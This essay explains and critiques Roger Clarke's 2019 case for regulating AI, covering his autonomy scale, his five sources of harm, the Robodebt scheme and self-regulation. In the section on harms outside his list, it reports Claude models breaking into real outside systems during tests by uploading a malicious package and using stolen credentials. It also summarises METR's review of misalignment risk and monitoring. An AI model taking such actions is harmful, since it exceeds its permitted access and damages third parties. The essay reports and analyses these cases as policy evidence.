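# Roger Clarke's 2019 case for public controls over artificial intelligence

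## Who Clarke is, what he wrote and what he means by AI

Roger Clarke is an Australian consultant and academic who has written since the 1980s about what information systems do to the people whose data they hold. In 2019 he published three linked articles on artificial intelligence (AI) in *Computer Law and Security Review*, a journal of technology law. The first, *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (Clarke, 2019), describes the dangers he saw in the technology, and the other two deal with what organisations and lawmakers should do about them.

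*Dr Roger Clarke*, his University of New South Wales (UNSW) profile page, lists two commerce degrees in information systems from that university and a doctorate from the Australian National University. His publications often deal with privacy and "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through data about them. He chaired the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, from 2006 to 2014. When the AI articles appeared, he ran his own firm in Canberra, Xamax Consultancy, held visiting professorships in law at UNSW and in computer science at the Australian National University, and was company secretary of the Internet Society of Australia. He therefore knew organisations both as a paid adviser and as a campaigner. The series reflects both roles, since the second article is much like a manual for managers and the third sets out a design for constraining them.

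Clarke's 2019 case draws on two earlier bodies of work. In one of them, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) read Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a thought experiment in engineering. Asimov's robots have three ranked laws built into them. They may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction; they must obey human orders unless that would break the first law; and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the other two. Clarke wanted to know whether rules like these could reliably control real machines, and he found several problems. In one story a human orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism. In another, whoever designs the robots can change whom the first law protects by changing the definition of a human. Often every available action carries some risk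 to someone, so the law doesn't determine what the robot should do, and the robot has to judge how much of a breach to tolerate.

By the time of the AI series, Clarke firmly rejected the idea of building rules into machines. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, Clarke (2019) wrote that Asimov's fiction had demonstrated the futility of the idea, and that no means exists to encode human values in an artefact (his word for any human-made thing, here a device or program) or to mediate conflicts among those values. He therefore had to look to rules for the organisations that build and use the machines, and the series ends with these. He had also written earlier about civilian drones, in four articles published in the same journal in 2014, one of them with the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. Many of the examples in the AI articles involve drones.

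### The three articles

The journal printed the series in reverse order, with the third article first and the first article last. In the article that begins the argument, Clarke describes AI, identifies five sources of harm in it and proposes new terms for the field. He closes by asking for a review of existing regulation in light of AI's risks, and says that new obligations on organisations will be necessary if adequate safeguards do not exist.

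The second article, *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (Clarke, 2019), is for organisations that want to behave well. It adapts ordinary corporate risk assessment to cover the risks to everyone a project affects, and condenses 30 earlier documents into 50 principles. Clarke proposes co-regulation only in the third article. Under this scheme, a statute sets the requirements and sanctions, while representatives of all the affected parties negotiate the detailed code. The first article contains the complaint and a general call for action, but no scheme.

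By early 2019, companies, professional bodies and governments had issued sets of AI principles, most of which Clarke classed as aspirations. The European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* shortly before he finished writing. He found few laws that dealt specifically with AI, apart from rules for self-driving vehicles and a European data protection provision on automated decisions about people.

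### What counts as AI

Clarke gives a definition that he presents as the conventional one. An artefact exhibits intelligence if it

1. shows "perception and cognition" of whatever matters in its surroundings,
2. has goals, and
3. works out what to do in order to reach them.

Clarke (2023), a later and fuller version of the same thinking, explains that the wording paraphrases several sources without quoting any. It also concedes that the test is easy to meet. The purpose for which someone writes a program gives it something like a goal, and the program can help to work out actions. Sorting cases by their similarity to a pattern is a limited kind of cognition, and a sensor adds a primitive kind of perception, so on this reading even a thermostat comes close to qualifying.

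The same test can also be too strict. A program that scores loan applicants only produces a number; the lender supplies the goal and takes the action. Clarke plainly means to include such programs, since unfair credit decisions are among the first harms he mentions. Clarke (2025), in *A Brief Backgrounder to 'Artificial Intelligence' (AI) and Related Fields*, notes that the European Commission, the Council of Europe and the OECD have settled on looser wording, roughly a computer-based system with some autonomy and some sense of objectives that draws inferences from inputs to generate outputs. He considers this definition weaker than his own, but it may be better for a regulator, because a law applies only to what its definition covers and the loan-scoring program fits the looser wording much more easily.

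The definition has little effect on the argument of the 2019 series, which depends more on its examples and its scope. Clarke excludes the design and use of AI for warfare or armed conflict but includes civil law enforcement and domestic national security. His case for controls therefore concerns civilian life and is not a position on autonomous weapons.

### Four technologies

Clarke's first example of AI is robotics. He treats a robot as both a computer and a machine. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, a program computes a response, and actuators such as motors or mechanical arms carry it out. Robots first succeeded in controlled places like factories and warehouses, and by 2019 drones and self-driving vehicles had brought them into contact with the public. But robotics is an awkward example of AI, because it is a way of acting on the world and almost any kind of program can control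 a robot. In *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'*, Clarke (2026) gives the industry's figure of about 4 million installed robots and thinks it likely that the large majority use no AI software.

His next example, cyborgisation, means enhancing a human being with technology. Most enhancements, including spectacles and plain hip replacements, fall outside AI. Clarke counts those that combine sensors, computation and an actuator, such as a heart pacemaker, a cochlear implant, or an artificial knee whose software keeps the wearer balanced. He admits that catalogues of AI do not usually include these devices. He includes them partly because direct intervention in the human body could become a flash-point for public concern.

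Rule-based expert systems store specialists' knowledge as a set of "if-then" statements, which may rest on theory, observation or just a hunch. The software receives the data of a case, applies the rules that fit, and draws an inference, for instance about whether a person is eligible for citizenship or credit. Clarke says a rule base only describes a domain and contains neither a problem nor a solution, whereas an ordinary program contains a step-by-step solution to a problem. To understand a result, a person needs to see which rules the software applied and which data triggered them, and not every system makes that possible.

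The neural network, the last of the four, matters most today. It consists of nodes joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Developers choose a learning algorithm and feed the network a training set of past cases, which the algorithm uses to set the weights. The network then applies these weights to new data to produce a result. Nobody has to model the problem beforehand. Any model of the world the network contains is implicit in the weights, which reflect the training set and the algorithm.

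Clarke illustrates the difference with a refused loan. With a conventional program, the lender can tell the applicant that their calculated disposable income fell below the threshold for the repayments. With an expert system, the lender may be able to name a disqualifying factor, though perhaps not every factor that counted. With a neural network, the lender can say only that the weights, as they stood when the network processed the applicant's data, produced a refusal.

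According to Clarke, the four technologies share three features. They lack transparency about how they arrive at inferences, decisions and (in robots and cyborgs) actions; they intrude into human affairs, either by their nature or because of where people use them; and their proponents make assumptions about data, often without checking them. The first feature fits some examples much better than others. It describes a neural network well, but designers can make an expert system open to inspection, and the engineer who wrote a pacemaker's software may understand it even if the patient doesn't. The shared feature is better described as the risk that a person may live with the consequences of a computation they cannot inspect. That description is enough for Clarke's purposes, but it would also cover a good deal of software that nobody calls AI.

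### Complementary artefact intelligence

Clarke argues that the field of AI has the wrong aim. The term "artificial intelligence" has never made clear what standard the intelligence should meet. He doubts the value of equalling human intelligence, because there were already 2.8 billion people in 1955, when the term was coined, and over 7 billion when he wrote, many of them under-employed. Surpassing human intelligence would require a way to measure superiority, and he asks whether humans, as the lesser intelligence, could reliably define a greater one.

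He would replace both aims with "complementary artefact intelligence", which has three conditions. It

1. "does things well that humans do poorly or cannot do at all",
2. works as one part of a larger system made up of people and other artefacts, and
3. has an interface with both that is effective, efficient and adaptable.

Human intelligence plus this kind of artefact intelligence gives what he calls augmented intelligence. The idea was not new to him. He traces it to a 1932 story by the science-fiction writer John Wyndham, and he had himself written in 1989 of "silicon workmates". In Clarke (2019), in *Guidelines for the Responsible Business Use of AI*, the working paper behind the series, there were only two conditions, with the interface folded into the second. (A companion term, "intellectics", covers artefacts that go beyond inference and act autonomously in the world.)

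Clarke applies the idea of complementary intelligence most clearly when he distinguishes a decision support system, which helps a person decide, from a decision system, which decides without one. But his historical examples of complementary intelligence include the fly-ball governor, a spinning regulator on a steam engine that makes adjustments without human approval. So complementarity, as he defines it, does not by itself require a person to be in charge of each decision.

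### The aim without the forecast

Clarke's 2019 proposal drew much of its force from a record of failed predictions about AI. He quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines capable of "any and all human functions in organisations" were much less than twenty-five years away. Clarke puts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast in the same class. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that computers would have intelligence indistinguishable from that of humans by the end of the 2020s. But that deadline has not yet passed, and a missed deadline is much stronger evidence against the forecaster than against the thing forecast.

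General-purpose models have since made Clarke's scepticism much harder to hold. A single model can now write software, draft text, work through mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer without being rebuilt for each job. Clarke has hardly changed his view. In early 2023 he predicted "another hard AI winter", meaning a collapse of funding and interest. In January 2026 he still described language models as simplistic because they work by generating a likely next word, and he saw in the enthusiasm around them the familiar signs that come before a bubble bursts. Neither the winter nor the burst had come by December 2026, so his forecasting here has been poor. His account of the mechanism is fair as far as it goes, but you can infer very little from it about which tasks a model can complete.

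Some of the reasoning behind Clarke's advice to build machines that complement people was weak even before his forecast failed. He pointed to the billions of human minds that already exist, but people usually lack a particular skill at a particular place and time, not intelligence in general. A machine as capable as a good doctor would greatly help a patient with no doctor nearby, however many people there are in the world. Clarke was willing to leave human-like AI to academic research, but called it a mistake to think that it has any application to real-world problems. General-purpose models have made that position very difficult to defend.

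One problem with the three conditions is that what humans "do poorly" depends on what they are compared with, so the conditions allow machines to take over more tasks as they improve. Clarke makes this comparison explicit in one of the 50 principles, where he tells designers to avoid replacing people unless the artefact is "demonstrably more capable", and even then to make sure the result complements human capabilities. The exception looked narrow when he wrote it, but with sufficiently capable machines it could cover most of the work, leaving people formally part of the system but with little to do.

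A different argument, which Clarke makes more briefly, survives. At the end of the first article he warns that a shift of power towards artefacts also moves power away from individuals and towards the organisations, mostly large, that control the artefacts. This worry grows stronger as machines improve. Clarke later wrote that people should keep making the decisions in which many parties have a stake and their values conflict. He bases this partly on what machines cannot do, a reason that weakens with every new model. He also bases it on accountability, because courts and ombudsmen need to get an explanation from whoever caused a harm. They still need one when a machine decides well, so the case for keeping people in such decisions can stand without his forecast, provided it rests on who must answer for the outcome.

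## The five sources of harm that Clarke finds in AI

Many people's fears about AI are sincere but too vague to act on. Clarke lists several, including the disruption of work as a source of income, the dominance of the powerful over the weak, and the loss of meaning in human life. In a sentence he thinks could guide responsible behaviour, he writes that AI gives rise to "errors of inference, of decision and of action". These errors come from artefacts that operate more or less independently. Nobody can explain the errors rationally, and it may be impossible to investigate, correct or compensate for them. He traces the problem to five factors: the autonomy of artefacts, assumptions about data, assumptions about how a system draws inferences, the opaqueness of that process, and a failure to hold anyone in the AI supply chain responsible.

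### Artefact autonomy

Clarke separates automation, in which a machine follows a procedure that somebody fixed in advance, from autonomy, which in humans means the capacity to decide and act independently. An artefact's autonomy may be only a large set of pre-programmed responses. In some machine-learning systems it goes further, because the responses change with experience. In both cases people have delegated a decision to an artefact rather than another person, and Clarke thinks organisations have little experience of the uncertainty that follows.

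Clarke treats autonomy as layered. At the lowest layer, a drone may keep itself level without the pilot noticing. At the next it may hold its course, and at the one above it may avoid collisions. Some drones can also choose where to land if they lose contact with the pilot. People still nearly always choose the mission. A designer has to decide how much control a human keeps over each function, and Clarke simplifies several earlier models into seven degrees of control.

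| Degree | What the artefact does | What the human controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Acts |
| 2 | Analyses the options | Decides among them |
| 3 | Advises on the options | Decides among them |
| 4 | Recommends an action | Approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Gives notice of an action | Can veto it |
| 6 | Acts and informs the controller | Can interrupt, suspend or cancel the action |
| 7 | Acts | Nothing |

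Degrees 1 to 4 are decision support, and from degree 5 up the artefact makes the decision. Clarke allows degree 7 for low-level functions that happen too fast for conscious human involvement. He reserves degree 1 for important decisions full of ambiguity and conflicting values, which he thinks artefacts cannot handle. For everything in between, he says only that degrees 2 to 4 suit some circumstances and degrees 5 and 6 suit others.

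Where Clarke does draw a line, he bases it on what the public will tolerate. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, he expected a ban on degree 7 in passenger aircraft, and he thought people were unlikely to accept even degrees 5 and 6 for less structured decisions. Public tolerance is a poor guide because people can accept a dangerous system or reject a safe one. A rule based on the speed of the decision and the conflict of values, both of which he mentions, would be better, especially if it also considered whether anyone can undo the result, which he leaves out.

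"Intellectics", Clarke's name for the study of "computers that do", covers the top three degrees of autonomy. With full autonomy, the artefact acts and no human can prevent it. With revocable autonomy, it informs a controller that it has acted, and the controller can interrupt. With overridable autonomy, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it. Elsewhere, Clarke calls both weaker forms revocable. He considers an artefact to have no autonomy if it recommends an action and cannot proceed until a human accepts the recommendation.

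The threshold test is clear but easy to pass on paper, because it doesn't require that the human have both the opportunity and the capacity to step in, as Clarke's definitions of revocable and overridable autonomy do. If a clerk must approve a recommendation every few seconds, with no time to read the file, the system stays below the threshold even though the software in effect makes the decisions. A regulator who adopted the test would need to add this condition.

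### Data and inferencing

Every inference depends on data. Clarke argues that each item must be accurate, complete and up to date, belong to the right person, describe the right attribute and have the meaning the inference relies on. Organisations that combine data from several sources seldom check whether the sources define things in the same way. They may "scrub" the data to remove errors, but Clarke calls this a dark art and notes that most techniques create some errors while correcting others.

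Clarke is scornful of the claim that errors disappear once there is enough data, though he grants that it holds in specific circumstances. It can hold for random errors, which tend to cancel out in an average, but errors that lean in one direction remain however many records there are. Even an accurate average doesn't help someone whose own record is wrong.

The next factor concerns the method that turns data into a conclusion. Clarke wants the method shown to suit the type of problem, preferably by both theory and testing, before anyone relies on it. A robot's success in a warehouse is little evidence that it will work on a public road. He also rejects the view that correlation is enough and explanation is optional.

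Much of Clarke's technical argument is about scales of measurement. A nominal scale only separates categories, such as renters and home-owners. An ordinal scale ranks them, as with good, better and best, but doesn't fix the distance between ranks. A cardinal scale has equal intervals, like degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a natural zero, like kelvin. An analyst who codes good, better and best as 1, 2 and 3 and takes an average is treating the two gaps as equal without evidence that they are.

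Missing values are a separate problem because most tools cannot process an empty cell, so the analyst has to fill it in. If one lender fills a blank income field with zero and another uses the average for all applicants, they may reach opposite decisions about the same person, even though neither value is evidence of that person's income.

Clarke overstates the difficulty when he writes that most of the powerful statistical tools assume ratio scales. Averages and ordinary regression need only equal intervals, and analysts routinely handle categories by turning each one into a yes-or-no variable. There are also sound ways to estimate missing values and to report how uncertain the estimates are. But people have to use these methods properly, so there is still a case for Clarke's remedy of independent analysis and certification before a system's inferences are used to make decisions with material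 consequences.

### Opaqueness

Neural networks are based more on data than on established theory, and a system that keeps learning may perform differently even when its context looks the same. Other techniques have a firmer basis in theory, but they have so many layers that people struggle to follow them. Clarke worries most about accountability. Someone who cannot find out why an organisation refused them will have trouble showing that the refusal was wrong. Clarke thinks organisations inevitably behave irresponsibly when they know they will escape blame.

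Clarke has since hardened this view, arguing in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework* (2026) that systems built on neural networks cannot generate explanations and are therefore incompatible with accountability. He wrote that explainable AI, the research field that tries to supply these explanations, "has produced little of value and remains aspirational".

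Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, partly supports Clarke. Nanda (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

Other work suggests that Clarke's verdict, "little of value", is too harsh a description of the research. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of papers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes a method that generates natural-language explanations of a model's internal activity. A model's own account of itself is a poor substitute for such methods. A July 2026 paper in the series found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, which sit on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Clarke's verdict is closer to the truth for a refused borrower, who needs a reason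 for one decision that a court could check, because a description of a network's internal activity does not by itself supply that reason.

Clarke's inference from "no explanation" to "no accountability" is harder to defend. He lists replication as one way to audit a decision, and a reviewer with access to a model can rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's income, to see whether the result changes. Anthropic used this technique to investigate incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Staff re-ran the models from chosen points in the record with altered evidence, and learned a good deal about what did and didn't influence the models' behaviour.

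Clarke objects that many systems constantly change their internal state and that nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. That is a good reason to make operators keep the model version and inputs behind each important decision. He also mentions strict liability, which would hold an organisation to account even without an explanation, because a reviewer who cannot get one finds for the claimant.

### Irresponsibility

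Clarke's last factor concerns human responsibility for AI. He argues that nobody has distinguished carefully enough between the stages that take AI from the laboratory to the field, and that responsibility becomes unclear between them. He proposes assigning a responsible party to each stage.

| Who is directly responsible | Stage | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Research | The underlying technology |
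| Engineers in research and development | Invention | Devices and programs that embody the technology |
| Developers | Innovation | Complete systems built around those artefacts |
| Purveyors | Dissemination | Systems in place at the customer's site |
| Users | Application | Effects on people and organisations |

"Users" includes organisations. In the earlier working paper, Clarke wrote "User Organisations and Individuals" in that row. He holds that every party in the table bears moral responsibility for the harm AI causes, and that each should have legal obligations in proportion to its role.

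The table is a sensible start, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame when several stages contribute to one harm. Suppose a lender adapts one company's general-purpose model, using data from a second company and software from a third. Opaqueness would make it difficult for a refused applicant to find out which of them was at fault. So a law may need to name one party whom the injured person can always pursue, and leave that party to recover its costs from the others.

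### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good test of the five factors. Clarke criticised it at length in *Centrelink's Big Data 'Robo-Debt' Fiasco of 2016-20* (2018), but he does not analyse it in detail in the AI article. The fullest account is the July 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry.

In its overview, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission explained how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department required the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread the earnings evenly over a period, often the one the employer had given.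 It then treated any apparent overpayment as a debt. Employers only had to specify the financial year in which the earnings were paid, but the law based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly declaring zero income for each. If the employer had reported the earnings against the whole year, the system divided A$26,000 by 26 and attributed A$1,000 to every fortnight. The person then appeared to have left A$13,000 undeclared while on benefit, and the system raised a debt that they did not owe. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the same calculation would have produced no debt.

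In Clarke's terms this is a problem of missing values. The department had no fortnightly figures from employers, so the system made them up by averaging. Averaging could be legitimate if, for example, the recipient confirmed that their income had been regular. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, are unlikely to have stable earnings. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Officials went ahead despite this result, which is a strong argument for independent certification.

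The scheme's degree of autonomy is less obvious. At degree 5 of Clarke's scale, a human controller of the system can veto its decisions, but the department wanted to remove its staff from the process wherever possible. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year; the new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years. Only the people accused of owing money had anything like a veto, because they got a letter and a chance to object. To do so, they might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. For someone who never saw the letter, the system in effect worked at degree 7.

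Opaqueness fits in a way that Clarke's article does not anticipate, because people concealed an averaging rule that anyone could have understood in a minute. When recipients confirmed their annual earnings, the department did not warn them that it would use the answer to average their income. Officials also left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet and falsely wrote that the way of assessing income would not change.

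One department designed the scheme, ran it and used the results, so a long supply chain did not blur responsibility. But formally assigning responsibility to a party evidently achieves little unless somebody enforces it. In 2020, when the government expected to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts, Clarke complained that no public servant or politician appeared to have suffered for it. The Commission later referred some individuals for further investigation, in a sealed chapter of its report.

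### Whether AI is the right target

Robodebt used no machine learning. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called it "not technically an AI system". In 2019 Clarke counted rule-based expert systems as AI, a category that might be stretched to include Robodebt. But in 2026 he criticised the EU's AI Act for a definition so broad that it would cover a bakery valuation program from 1951. He argued that his own definition better separates AI systems that pose serious threats from conventional software that follows procedures or rules. Robodebt is awkward for Clarke because it was conventional software that followed rules, yet it seriously harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

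The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) directed its main recommendations at automation in general. It recommended that wherever government automates decisions, the people affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit such systems. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee used a similarly wide definition, which includes software that only guides a human through the relevant facts and law.

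For decisions about individuals, this is the better target. A wrongful debt does the same damage whether it comes from a neural network or from a division by 26, and a law limited to AI would lead to arguments about which programs qualify. It still makes sense to add duties to test software whose reasoning nobody can read, and to keep records of its decisions, on top of the general rules. Anyone who saw Robodebt's rule could identify the false assumption in it. A neural network trained on past debt decisions might contain the same assumption without it appearing in any line of code, and finding it would take careful testing.

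### Harms outside the list

Some of the harm AI does is not error in Clarke's sense. In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to get into a security company's database. Clarke's autonomy factor fits well, because the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without human intervention. The models also misread evidence that the systems were real, which is an error of inference. But Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and none of the five factors covers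 that. The factors also omit deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a capable model to break into a bank gets the action they wanted, and better data or a fuller explanation would not protect the bank.

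## Why Clarke thinks law must step in

A technology can do harm without needing a new law, because competition, public anger, existing law or the good sense of the people who run it may already keep the harm in check. Clarke considers these possibilities, mostly in the third article, and finds them insufficient. Put in order, his argument is:

1. AI poses substantial threats.
2. Natural controls, meaning limits that arise without deliberate regulation, do not contain them.
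3. Existing laws fit AI poorly.
4. Organisations and industries will not regulate themselves effectively.
5. The precautionary principle applies when people suspect an activity of causing harm and nobody has shown that it is safe.

Clarke concludes that lawmakers should act before organisations develop and deploy AI. Robodebt makes the first premise easy to accept for automated decisions about people, although it is better evidence about automation than about AI. The other premises need more testing.

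### Natural controls

Clarke thinks that anyone who wants to regulate should first ask what is inadequate about the way things already work and how intervention would improve it. Often not much is wrong, because other limits already restrain an invention. Investors may refuse to fund it, or it may cost more to run than it earns. The infrastructure it needs may not exist, as when nineteenth-century metallurgy could not support Charles Babbage's computing engines. Competitors, customers, employees, insurers and the public may also resist it.

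Clarke's case study of public pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a stall-prevention feature that pilots could not in practice override. The aircraft was taken out of service, so the control worked, but only after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 had killed more than 300 people. It is also doubtful that this was a natural control, because Clarke's own source for the grounding is an emergency order from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Public anger may have hastened the order, but a regulator with legal powers had to issue it. Clarke counts regulators' power among the natural controls, which makes the category so broad that it includes some of the regulation that natural controls are supposed to make unnecessary.

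An air crash is also hard to hide. Clarke expects natural controls to be weaker where the public cannot see a technology at work, where the system is complex, or where a few powerful players dominate. A wrongly refused loan gets no news coverage, and the applicant may never learn of the mistake.

Clarke also uses economists' reasons for intervention. Some economists accept only market failure as a reason, but Joseph Stiglitz adds market irrationality (such as panics that lead stock exchanges to halt trading) and distributive justice. Clarke finds all three in AI. His evidence of market failure is that companies had deployed several AI technologies without any meaningful self-regulation. He sees irrationality in organisations that naively believe AI's promoters, and injustice in decisions about credit and welfare that people cannot effectively appeal.

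The first of these examples is weak, because a lack of self-regulation is not what economists usually mean by market failure. Clarke could have drawn a better one from the second article, where he uses the word "usee" for someone who is affected by a system but does not use it. When a lender buys scoring software, it agrees on a price with the vendor, and the applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has no part in the deal. Neither the lender nor the vendor bears all the harm from the error, so competition gives them too little reason to prevent it. Welfare decisions need a different argument, because a government department has no competitors.

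### Existing law

Plenty of law already applies to AI, including contract, consumer protection, product liability, negligence, discrimination and data protection law. Clarke complains that lawmakers wrote most of it for older technology, so nobody knows how a court will apply it until a dispute arises. Developers face delay and extra cost as a result. Injured people may find the courts too slow or expensive to help. Newer laws did not always help either. South Korea's 2008 statute on intelligent robots mentions a charter of ethics for the people who make and use them, but the charter does not appear to exist.

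Clarke's survey is brief, and he does not work through a case in which existing law failed to deal with AI. He also allows that AI may prove less disruptive than its promoters claim, in which case the laws would need little adjustment. In Robodebt, the law already based welfare entitlement on a person's income in each fortnight, but the department averaged people's income anyway, which suggests that the wording of the law is not always the problem. The victims needed a quick and cheap way to enforce the existing law. This supports Clarke's point about access to justice more than his point about ill-fitting laws.

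Lawmakers can also strengthen natural controls instead of replacing them. Clarke suggests that strict liability would make the operators of drones and driverless cars much more careful, and he mentions a proposal for compulsory insurance. These measures leave operators to work out how to be safe. Clarke gives little reason to think they would be inadequate where the harm is visible and money can repair it.

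### What organisations can do for themselves

Clarke argues against self-regulation partly because company law requires directors to act in the best interests of their company. They can consider other people when that helps the company, for instance by protecting its reputation, but Clarke thinks this is a poor foundation for responsible AI. He also considers industry codes weak, because the worst suppliers ignore them and competition leads the better ones to weaken their own commitment. The codes then end up concealing the lack of safeguards.

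He nevertheless wrote the second article for organisations that are willing to try. In an ordinary risk assessment, an organisation lists the things it values, the threats to them and the safeguards it already has. It works out which risks remain, then chooses new safeguards, implements them and reviews the result. Harm to outsiders counts only if it also harms the organisation. Clarke proposes repeating the analysis from the standpoint of each affected group and using all the results to design the safeguards. For example, a lender would assess its own risks, starting with unpaid loans, and then assess the risks to applicants, starting with wrongful refusal.

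This process makes it harder to overlook people, but the organisation remains in charge. Clarke suggests the organisation may do best to run the studies itself, because it could struggle to absorb outsiders' independent assessments. He says it must balance conflicting interests but doesn't explain how. He offered medical implants as one possible model, a field where manufacturers run careful pilot studies with patients and clinicians. Less than a year later, in *Principles for Responsible AI*, Clarke (2020) acknowledged that investigative journalists had cast considerable doubt on how well that field protects patients.

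Assessors can check against the 50 principles, which Clarke phrases as instructions and groups under ten themes.

| Theme | Number of principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assess impacts | 9 | Show that the promised benefits are achievable |
| Complement humans | 2 | Design the system as an aid to people |
| Ensure human control | 7 | Have a person review decisions before anyone acts on them |
| Ensure safety and wellbeing | 6 | Avoid manipulating vulnerable people |
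| Respect human values and rights | 6 | Avoid unfair discrimination |
| Deliver transparency and auditability | 3 | Give explanations that people can understand |
| Embed quality assurance | 9 | Test results and fix the problems found |
| Be robust and resilient | 4 | Recover promptly from incidents |
| Ensure accountability | 2 | Make it easy to find out who is responsible |
| Enforce and accept sanctions | 2 | Comply with external complaints processes |

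The principles can conflict with what people want. Under one of them, providers should not make a service conditional on accepting AI, but a patient who wants a life-sustaining pacemaker has to accept the software inside it. Clarke therefore calls the principles guidelines that need to be applied intelligently.

### The 30 documents

Clarke drew his 50 principles from 30 documents, 22 about AI and 8 about the ethics of information technology more generally. He then counted how many of the principles each document reflected, and the average was 10. Although he gave credit for any trace of a principle, only 11 documents called for an impact assessment and only 14 for effective remedies.

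| Documents | Average share of the 50 principles |
|---|---|
| 9 from government organisations | 25% |
| 6 from non-government organisations | 23% |
| 4 from academics | 23% |
| 11 from companies, industry bodies, joint associations and professional bodies | 13% |

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines scored highest, at 74%. When the OECD published its AI principles shortly afterwards, Clarke gave them 40% and called the result "highly inadequate".

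The low average is partly a result of the method, because Clarke compiled the list of principles from the same documents he scored against it. Suppose ten documents contain five principles each and have none in common. The combined list has 50 principles, so every document scores 10%, however good it is for its own purpose. A guide to robot safety lowers the average by leaving out matters that concern credit scoring. Clarke also presents as a separate finding that each principle appeared, on average, in only 6 of the 30 documents, but this follows from the average of 10 principles per document. Thirty documents with 10 principles each make 300 matches, or an average of 6 for each of the 50 principles.

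Clarke did the scoring himself and also decided what counted as a separate principle. He lists human control over AI and human control over its autonomous behaviour as two principles, so a document that deals with both in one sentence can score twice. *Responsible AI Technologies, Artefacts, Systems and Applications* (Clarke 2019) traces each principle to its sources, so readers can at least check his work. One principle, that developers should show the promised benefits to be achievable, came from none of the documents. The principle against replacing people came only from the Commission's guidelines, so their high score rests partly on a principle taken from them.

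The OECD's score is fairer because its document came too late to influence Clarke's list, and it was twice the average for the documents that did influence it. The gap between industry and public-interest documents is harder to dismiss, because Clarke measured both against the same list, although longer documents would tend to score higher. But all these scores measure only what organisations wrote. A company could publish all 50 principles and follow none of them, so the case against self-regulation needs evidence of how organisations behave.

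### Self-regulation at the leading AI companies

Clarke doubted that AI companies could regulate themselves, partly because he thought many of them were small, unstable and short-lived, with no strong industry structure. This does not describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models in December 2026. The description was also hard to reconcile with his argument that natural controls fail where a few powerful players dominate.

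A few large companies can agree on rules and watch each other more easily than thousands of start-ups can. But Clarke also thinks industry self-regulation works only when outsiders are powerful enough to make it benefit the people it should protect, which is harder when a few companies dominate the industry.

Some of the leading companies now let outsiders examine their safety claims. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from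 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that did not appear in the public version.

This is better than Clarke expected of self-regulation, since a company showed an outsider unflattering evidence and the outsider published a critical verdict. But METR cannot order Anthropic to fix anything. The reassuring part of its verdict also depends on the models' limited abilities, so it may not hold as the models improve.

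Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A large company's request for regulation deserves some suspicion, because the cost of compliance can keep out smaller rivals, and Clarke himself warns that powerful voices shape statutes behind the scenes. But the request fits Clarke's point about competition, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and a law can bind them all. METR's review and Amodei's proposal are better evidence than the 30 documents' scores that voluntary measures are not enough.

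### The precautionary principle

Clarke describes two forms of precaution. The strong form, which he says exists in some environmental laws, requires people to act to avoid or reduce a "morally unacceptable harm" that is plausible but uncertain. The weaker form puts the burden of proof on whoever takes an action, if people suspect that the action causes harm and there is no scientific consensus that it is harmless.

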